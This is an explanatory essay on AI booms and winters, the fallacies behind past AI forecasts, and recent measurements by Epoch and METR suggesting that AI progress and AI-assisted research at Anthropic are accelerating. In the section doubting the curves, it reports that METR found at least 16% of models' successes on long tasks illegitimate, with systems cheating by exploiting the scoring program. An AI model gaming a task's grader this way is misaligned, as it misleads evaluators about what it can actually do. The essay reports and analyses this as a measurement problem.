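Later accounts have also exaggerated some of the promises. In describing the boom, The Conversation reports that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence by the mid to late 1970s, but Minsky maintained that the magazine that printed the remark had misquoted him. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review of the old predictions by the funder Coefficient Giving, concludes that people commonly exaggerate the hype of 1956 to 1973, although hype did peak in those years.

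### Expert systems and the warning of 1984

The second boom began with working products called expert systems. These apply rules of the form "if this, then that", which their builders write after interviewing specialists. Haigh's account in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) starts with Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds, and Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. XCON, the commercial showpiece, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into plans for the factory. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

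Edward Feigenbaum, who led the work at Stanford, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional. He also warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless Washington spent heavily. Japan's government was then funding the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason logically and converse in ordinary language. The project cost about $400 million between 1982 and 1992. The Pentagon's agency, by then renamed DARPA, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme of roughly $1 billion over ten years, and promised self-driving military vehicles. Britain and the European Community also started programmes.

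Lenat, whose article had drawn Hanson into the field, began the most ambitious project, Cyc. It was meant to store enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading, and Lenat estimated that writing it down would take about 2,000 person-years. Haigh says an industrial consortium gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures may describe the whole consortium, since 400 people would have finished the estimated work in five years. Cyc now holds some 30 million rules, and a company still develops and licenses it, but it never became the general reasoner Lenat had in mind.

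Drew McDermott gave his warning at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an event that had begun to feel like a trade show. His scenario, which he called unlikely, was specific enough to check. Besides the failed start-ups and renamed projects, he imagined that within five years Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles couldn't drive, the Fifth Generation would fail, the Japanese government would immediately leave computing, and large companies would lose interest. The name "AI winter" was an analogy with nuclear winter, which scientists were then debating.

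Most of it happened, though less completely. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and redirected its computing money towards numerical work. Japan continued the Fifth Generation project until 1992 but found little use for its machines. Much of the expert-systems industry disappeared. Companies that still used rule-based programs began calling them "business logic".

The rules in expert systems failed in situations nobody had foreseen, because specialists rely on a great deal of knowledge they can't put into words. The systems were also expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. The systems probably still saved DEC money, because even at $150,000 each the staff would have cost about $9 million a year, far less than the $40 million a year DEC claimed to save. Few other companies had a problem worth that much to solve, and the shortage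 of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

The collapse of the Lisp machine market, one of the best-known failures of the period, had a different cause. Computers improved faster than the AI industry had planned for. Lisp was the main programming language of American AI, and two MIT spin-offs, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough at a much lower price. Lisp Machines went bankrupt that year and Symbolics followed in 1993. The researcher James Hendler, whose account Wilson summarises, counts the sudden drop in hardware prices among the causes of the winter.

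### Why the early successes misled people

During the first boom, the RAND Corporation, where Newell and Simon had done their early work, hired Dreyfus to assess its AI research (Brey, 2001). He described a recurrent pattern of dramatic early success followed by sudden, unexpected difficulty. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that the mistake behind this pattern was to believe that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. Someone who believes this will see a program that solves simple problems as partway to one that solves hard ones.

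He later called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer and then critic of machine translation. Mitchell lists it first among her four fallacies and repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who likened it to a monkey climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon. If the monkey climbs ten metres, then twenty, then forty, it sets a record each time and doubles its rate of progress. A claim of unprecedented progress would be true, but the monkey still couldn't reach the moon by climbing. Judging how far a first success has advanced towards a goal requires knowing how much work remains and whether the same approach can reach the goal at all. Hanson recalls in his interview with AI Impacts that many people in the 1960s thought solving chess would amount to solving everything, because they didn't appreciate how varied other tasks are.

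One reason why the second step was so much harder is combinatorial explosion, the growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. Suppose a program has ten choices at every step and must find the one sequence that works. The number of sequences is 10 multiplied by itself once for each step:

| Steps to the solution | Sequences | Time to check them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
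| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 3.2 million years |

A computer a thousand times faster would manage only three more steps in the same time. An audience that sees the five-step problem solved in a tenth of a second may still expect twenty steps to take a little longer, or to need a better computer. Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment in AI on how quickly the number of possible sequences grows. During the 1970s, theorists showed that many of the field's standard problems belong to a class for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Progress was still possible, because a program that can tell which sequences to ignore has far fewer to check. Chess programs improved in this way and by running on faster machines.

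Researchers kept the explosion under control by choosing very small worlds. The most admired program of this kind was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at MIT. It answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, including complicated ones such as whether any object was larger than all the pyramids yet narrower than whatever it stood on. Textbooks reprinted its dialogue with Winograd for decades. Winograd later said that he had scripted the dialogue carefully, and that the program was never robust enough to work reliably even on its blocks. A transcript like that shows the best a system can do but not how often it fails, which determines whether anyone can use it.

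The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what people find easy is easy for machines. People walk and recognise faces without effort because those abilities evolved over a very long time, while chess and algebra feel hard because we are bad at them. Someone who ranks tasks by human difficulty will therefore overrate a program that plays chess. A recent example she gives is Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second.

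Mitchell takes her third fallacy from McDermott, who complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he ought to prove. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. She thinks that human thought depends on having a body, so a plan to build a disembodied mind may leave out much of the work.

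These arguments explain well why people in a boom expect too much, but they have been less reliable for predicting what machines will eventually do. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and held that significant progress in two of them would require a completely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. Those two areas included translation, the recognition of distorted patterns, chess and Go. Digital computers now do all of these well, though for most of them they run large neural networks that look more like the brain than anything Newell and Simon proposed. Papert was right about these tasks when he replied in the 1960s, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist.

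Something similar has happened to one of Mitchell's examples. In 2021 her cases of the first-step fallacy included the description of GPT-3, a program that generates text, as a "step toward general intelligence". Developers have since extended the same method to build successors that can do a much wider range of tasks. It is still unknown whether this method will lead to general intelligence, but GPT-3 was more of a step toward it than a monkey climbing a tree is toward reaching the moon. The first-step fallacy is a reason not to assume that a success is a first step, but it doesn't help identify which successes are.

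### The historians' reply

Haigh accepts the story of the 1980s but rejects the story of an AI winter in the 1970s. AI researchers formed a special interest group, SIGART, within the main American computing society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), in 1966. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst five years of the winter, it had 3,500. Membership grew by roughly 19% a year before the supposed winter and about 23% a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the general growth of computing explains only a small part of the rise.

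Haigh cites other signs of growth in the 1970s. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the decade, after stalling in the mid-1960s, a period most histories treat as a golden age. The 1977 international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants. Researchers wrote seven AI textbooks between 1971 and 1977 and founded the AAAI in 1979.

None of these figures measures funding. Joining a society takes little commitment, and books can mention AI to mock it. Haigh doesn't deny that the leading laboratories suffered, and the podcast network TWiT, summarizing his views, describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. He points out that people from those places gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their bad decade came to be remembered as the whole field's. He presents the membership figures as a first step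 and only suspects that counts of students, researchers and papers would show the same pattern. But an AI winter means a fall in interest as well as funding, and the evidence that interest fell during the 1970s is poor.

The AI winter that began in the late 1980s is visible in conference attendance and book mentions. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. But the decline may have been mainly American and British, because AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

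Research continued during the slump, often under other names. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group had given up writing rules of language and was using a large body of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow another. The text included 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending an antitrust suit. In 1984 the system could recognise 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, home computers could take dictation. Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and banks used them to process cheques from 1996. In the 1970s many AI researchers had thought that a machine could not parse sentences such as "Fruit flies like a banana" without knowledge of the world. Haigh remarks that, by this logic, speech recognition would still not exist.

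Moravec published his claim of sudden progress in 1998, within about a year of the lowest conference attendance on record. He wrote it during an AI winter, so at least one careful claim of unprecedented progress was not a product of a boom.

The expert-systems bust also looks less inevitable when compared with the success of relational databases, which store records in linked tables. Both technologies went through the same early stages at about the same time, with disputed ideas, impressive prototypes, Turing Awards and start-ups close to universities. Relational databases became standard in business, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the world's most valuable software companies. An investor in 1984 who judged only by the enthusiasm and the demonstrations couldn't easily have told the two apart.

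### How many booms there have been

Other writers think the standard history leaves out some booms. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) redrew sixteen charts of AI's ups and downs on one scale from −10 to +10. The combined chart shows 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none of the sixteen mentions the Semantic Web, a plan published in 2001 to label web pages so that programs could reason about them and act for their users. The plan set off about a decade of busy research and then faded. Hyvönen has long worked on the Semantic Web, so he has some reason to want it remembered, but the charts do omit it. The people who drew the charts probably also borrowed from one another. Haigh traces the idea of a 1970s winter more to online summaries than to scholarly history.

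The same paper describes an earlier wave of excitement about software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a network. A 1996 review warned that an information-based organisation that didn't invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, its author co-wrote an article admitting that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen conclude that AI has had many overlapping cycles, one or more for each technique.

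Chauvet dates three rounds of success and criticism to 1958, 1988 and 2018, each 30 years apart. This regular spacing depends on dating Dreyfus's critique to 1958, but RAND published it in December 1965, which makes the gaps 23 and 30 years.

The number of completed booms before the present one therefore depends on what a writer counts:

| Count | What it includes | Completed before the present boom |
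|---|---|---|
| Haigh | Booms that ended in a general AI winter | 1 |
| Coefficient Giving | Major hype about human-level AI | 1 |
| Mitchell | AI springs followed by winters | 2 |
| Chauvet | Rounds of success and then criticism | 2 |
| Pitkäranta and Hyvönen | The two usual booms and the Semantic Web | 3 |
| Hanson | Booms of interest in automation since the 1910s | 4 |

Adding the scare of the 1820s would bring Hanson's total to five. Coefficient Giving's count is low because it finds that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow programs, and that few experts after 1973 spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A sceptic therefore can't simply count expert systems as a failed promise of human-level AI.

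The episodes are also not fully independent. Strategic Computing and the British and European programmes were all reactions to Japan's, so the four count as one boom. The perceptron, machine translation and the Logic Theorist could be counted separately because they failed to scale up for partly different technical reasons, but they drew on the same few sponsors in the same Cold War years. Hanson reasons that if people have forecast rapid automation five times and been wrong each time, the chance that they are right now is perhaps no more than one in five. Haigh counts only one AI winter, so the same reasoning applied to his count would start from a single case.

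## The view that measurements now show faster progress

One to five earlier booms are too few to settle whether the present one is different. When Hanson asked in 2019 for evidence that it was, an optimist could have offered little more than a list of achievements. Researchers have since built two series that place AI systems from different years on a common scale, and both start rising faster in 2024. People who think recent progress is exceptional rely mainly on these series and, since November 2026, on measurements that outsiders made inside one AI company.

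### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark is useful for only a few years. Once systems saturate it, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare scores on the two directly. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how this left the field without a long trend line.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, solves the problem of comparison by using models that took several tests to link those tests together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than fifty benchmarks and gives each model one score. The method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. In simplified form, it assumes that:

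expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch has only the scores, so it searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores at once.

As an invented example, suppose a is 0.1 for both an easy test and a hard one. An old model scores 50% on the easy test. A newer one scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, and the newest scores 88% on the hard test. By the formula, each rise from 50% to 88% corresponds to 20 points of capability, so the newest model is 40 points above the old one, even though nobody gave the old model the hard test.

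On this scale, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. If those odds grow at a steady percentage rate, the score rises in a straight line. Steady percentage growth explains why most of the oil in Carter's example was used recently, but it can't produce acceleration on the ECI. Acceleration on the ECI is therefore more informative than a record number of papers or dollars.

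The scale is still a convention, and equal steps on it may not be equal amounts of progress. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points.

### The break in April 2024

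To look for acceleration, Epoch AI took the best score at each date and fitted two straight lines with a break between them. The best fit put the break in April 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterward, roughly 90% faster. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 for this comparison and warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The slow early rate, and so the size of the acceleration, depends partly on those scores.

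In a separate analysis, Epoch AI tested how well several kinds of curve fit four metrics from 2023 onwards. Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, first appeared in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. They started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models.

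Later readings are similar. Epoch AI now reports that the best ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The best score rose 20 points from November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, to November 2026, going from 154 to 174 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that gain came in a jump in the final month, and it is too early to tell whether a steeper trend has begun.

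### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures progress in working time. Its researchers collected tasks, mostly in software, that range from single steps taking a person a few seconds to research problems on which experts need a full day. They timed skilled people on many of the tasks and estimated the time for others. Then they ran each AI system on the tasks and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

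chance of success on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h ÷ t)))

The horizon h is the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimate of the model's time horizon, which was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers determine the whole curve of success rate against task length, which implies a 90% success rate only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so the estimate doesn't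 mean that the model works unattended for five hours.

METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks and without some flawed ones. In March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12 but left the trend almost unchanged:

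| Period and edition | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, first edition | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2023, after the March correction | 129 days (range 104 to 158) | 7.1-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The shorter periods leave out the slow early years, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of starting date. They also contain fewer models, which makes their trends less certain. Changing the test set also made growth since 2023 look about a quarter faster than it did on the original tasks, where the doubling time was 165 days.

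### Minutes and doublings

METR's January figures show how much an impression of acceleration can depend on the scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes that August. The increase of 154 minutes in about six months was more than twice all the earlier growth. Measured in minutes per month, the horizon grew about 34 times as fast as it had on average between February 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and February 2025.

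Much of this gain would have come from steady doubling. The horizon had doubled every 174 days on average, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to those 60 minutes. At that pace it would have reached 115 minutes by GPT-5's release. An enthusiast could then have announced that six months had added almost as many minutes as all the years before, even though the doubling time had not shortened.

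| Period | Horizon | Minutes added | Doublings | Doublings per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 to Feb 2025 | 2 seconds to 60 minutes | 60 | 10.8 | 0.15 |
| Mar 2023 to Feb 2025 | 3.5 to 60 minutes | 56.5 | 4.1 | 0.18 |
| Feb to Aug 2025 | 60 to 214 minutes | 154 | 1.8 | 0.34 |
| Aug to Nov 2025 | 214 to 320 minutes | 106 | 0.6 | 0.16 |

Measured in doublings, the speed-up is 2.3-fold rather than 34-fold, or just under twofold compared with the previous two years. That is still a substantial acceleration, but it depends on the end date chosen. In the next three and a half months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled no faster than it had before 2025.

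Three months after that, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter, attributes much of the impression of accelerating progress to this result, which was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The horizon rises in jumps when new models are released, so the interval between two releases is too short to show a trend. Over the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled roughly every three to four months, so most of the acceleration still appears over the longer period.

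Revenue growth has also accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He also noted that this could mislead, because OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if two companies grow at constant rates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, and the slower one starts with 90% of the revenue, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

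Epoch's two lines show a similar effect. The best score in AI began rising faster when a quickly improving family of models overtook a slowly improving one, even if neither family sped up. The performance of the best systems did accelerate, but this gives no reason to expect further acceleration unless a third family appears that improves even faster.

### Doubts about the curves

Two straight lines nearly always fit the data better than one when the analyst picks the date of the break after seeing the data, because the second line can follow the noise. Epoch's comparison of curves addresses this by cross-validation, which involves hiding some of the data, fitting each curve to the rest and checking how well it predicts the hidden part. This removes the extra line's advantage from following noise, since doing so does not improve its predictions of the hidden data.

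The best ECI score rose from 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later. At the old rate of 8 points a year, it would have reached 162, and at 15 points a year, 169. Refitting the index may have moved these scores by a few points, but probably not by the 12 points between 162 and 174.

The agreement between Epoch and METR is weaker evidence of faster progress than it looks. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons, which it dated to October 2024, six months after the break in its own index. Both series rely heavily on problems with answers that a computer can check, and AI companies had begun to train their models on such problems. If that training improved test scores more than general ability, both series would have accelerated together.

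METR's measurements are also least certain for the newest models. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence range was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old tasks. At the recent pace, a 2.3-fold increase takes about five months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached about 17 hours in April 2026. As of October, METR had not published time horizons for the newest models, so its series can't show whether the pace changed in the second half of 2026.

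Long tasks also give a system more opportunity to cheat, for example by exploiting the program that scores the task. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. If this share applied to a model whose success rate falls as slowly with task length as that of Opus 4.5, disallowing the cheating would cut its horizon roughly in half. The model would need a recorded success rate of about 60% to succeed honestly half of the time, and it reaches that rate only on tasks about half as long. If earlier models cheated just as often, their horizons would fall too and the doubling time would stay the same, but a rise in cheating would make progress look faster.

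Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI forecasts, objects to the 50% bar. A worker who fails at half of their assigned tasks is of limited use, and Opus 4.5's horizon falls from nearly five hours at 50% to 27 minutes at 80%. The Decoder noted that older models had about the same 80% horizon. Over a longer period, though, METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80%. This follows from the formula if the curves keep the same steepness, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles equally often. Marcus's objection therefore applies much more to claims about what systems can reliably do than to claims about acceleration.

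Some of the progress came from spending. By Globaia's figures, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Steady growth could explain a steady rise in scores, but it can't by itself explain why the rise became steeper. Matheus Popst suggests a better explanation in a comment on the Alignment Forum. He thinks the companies were expanding expensive training methods from a very low starting point, which would produce a temporary acceleration. Epoch associates the acceleration with reasoning models and with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

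Computing power for reinforcement learning cannot keep growing much faster than a company's total computing power, as an invented example shows. If reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 50% in a year while the total grows fivefold, its computing power grows 250-fold. The share can then at most double, so in later years computing power for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total. An acceleration that depended on the 250-fold increase would fade.

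The ECI scores suggest that the change was more than a one-time gain. The best score rose by 6 points in the three months between o1-mini and the full o1 in December 2024, which looks like the jump that Epoch described. It then rose by about 11 points in the eleven months from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, or 12 points a year. This is slower than Epoch's headline figure of 14 or 15 points a year, but 1.5 times the rate before April 2024. The best score rose by another 20 points in the following year, which is hard to attribute to the arrival of reasoning models two years earlier.

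### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A lasting acceleration could also come from AI systems that help build their successors. Popst points out that this cannot explain the 2024 break, which came at least 18 months before he thinks AI coding tools sped up any researcher's work. Any such effect should appear from late 2025 onwards.

Anthropic has published a good deal of evidence that its staff use AI heavily. *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. It also reports results on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that requires a system to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. These figures show that AI can do parts of research, but progress also depends on the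 other parts.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much eight times as much code increases research output. He concludes that if each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model implies that coding tools more than doubled a researcher's output. In a common kind of model, if 1% more code raises research output by a third of 1%, eight times as much code doubles output, because 2 is the cube root of 8. But if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises to about 1.6 times its earlier level. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

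Surveys of staff give much larger and less believable numbers. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers had misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower.

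Others had raised similar doubts earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR criticised the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to say exactly what it had asked its staff and how long they had spent answering.

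Anthropic's more useful test looks at results. Its safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of AI progress as a threshold, so the company checks whether its models' scores keep rising at twice their earlier rate. It measures this on the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. Eight models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, scored close to a line that rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. The next release, Opus 4.7, was only 1 point above it. Mythos Preview could be the start of a steeper trend or just one good model.

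Later models made a steeper line more likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and later at about 1.7-fold in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Both figures are below two, but the uncertainty is large enough to include a twofold speed-up.

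Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR then studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's ratio is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

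METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, mostly by assisting researchers, and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from these figures that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The result therefore surprised forecasters who already expected rapid progress, which makes it harder to dismiss as enthusiasts' usual optimism.

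The twofold figure may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR added other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, but it may be too low if the competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

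Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found especially informative. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic. Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement, although METR had good access and doesn't accept payment from AI companies.

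The evidence from OpenAI gives this view less support. In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam read the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. His reading and METR's finding could both be true, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and much of research consists of deciding which task to attempt.

Even a true doubling of the pace might not lead to further acceleration. AI that speeds up research produces better AI, which can speed up research again, but the remaining problems may also get harder. Suppose each round of improvement makes research 20% faster but the next round 10% harder. The pace then rises by about 9% per round (1.2 / 1.1 ≈ 1.09). If each round instead makes research 10% faster and the next round 20% harder, the pace falls by about 8% per round, even though AI helps more every time. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop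 progress within twelve months, but it was not confident in this view, which changed several times during the study.

METR's data also fit a single jump, perhaps from one larger training run, followed by steady progress. Scores in 2027 should help to distinguish between the possibilities. If the pace of October 2026 holds, Anthropic's models should gain about 29 points on its index that year. In the model that Lifland and colleagues use, a self-reinforcing process would instead fit four to five years of progress at the old rate into that year, or 60 to 75 points.

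## How accurate past forecasts of AI were

METR's findings at Anthropic surprised people who already expected rapid progress. In the best-known failures of AI forecasting, by contrast, machines arrived long after the promised date. Anyone can list embarrassing predictions of either kind, so a few famous misses are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Judging them fairly requires a whole collection of forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

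### Always twenty years away

The most cited collection of AI predictions comes from a literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They gathered 257 predictions dating back to 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

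The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but forecasters were more consistent about how many years ahead they placed human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

A forecaster who said in 1960 that AI was twenty years away and one who said the same in 2010 can't both be right. One popular explanation for why forecasters keep choosing twenty years is that it's close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction before the researcher retires. Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected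 death.

One reason to expect poor forecasts from experts is that people develop good judgement on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and forecasters of the first human-level machine get no feedback for decades.

Their comparison of experts with non-experts, however, turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by occupation:

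| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although some contain very few people. The difference does not show that the AGI researchers know more. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that a gap like this would be expected if people who think AGI is near are more likely to go and work on it. That effect is hard to separate from real knowledge.

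AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the collection without duplicates or survey averages, which has 65 predictions instead of 95. In it, forecasters before and after 2000 expected AI in a similar number of years, but all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been 1 in 64. Early forecasters, or at least those who published a date, were probably unusually optimistic.

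### Which forecasts people remember

Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources for a review published by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Simon's prediction that machines would do any work a man can do looks less extreme in context, because in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in rough physical surroundings and in some face-to-face services.

The mathematician I. J. Good earned his reputation for bold forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century at all, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years. Both periods passed without such a machine. Good was more careful than most forecasters because he stated his uncertainty, but his ranges were too narrow.

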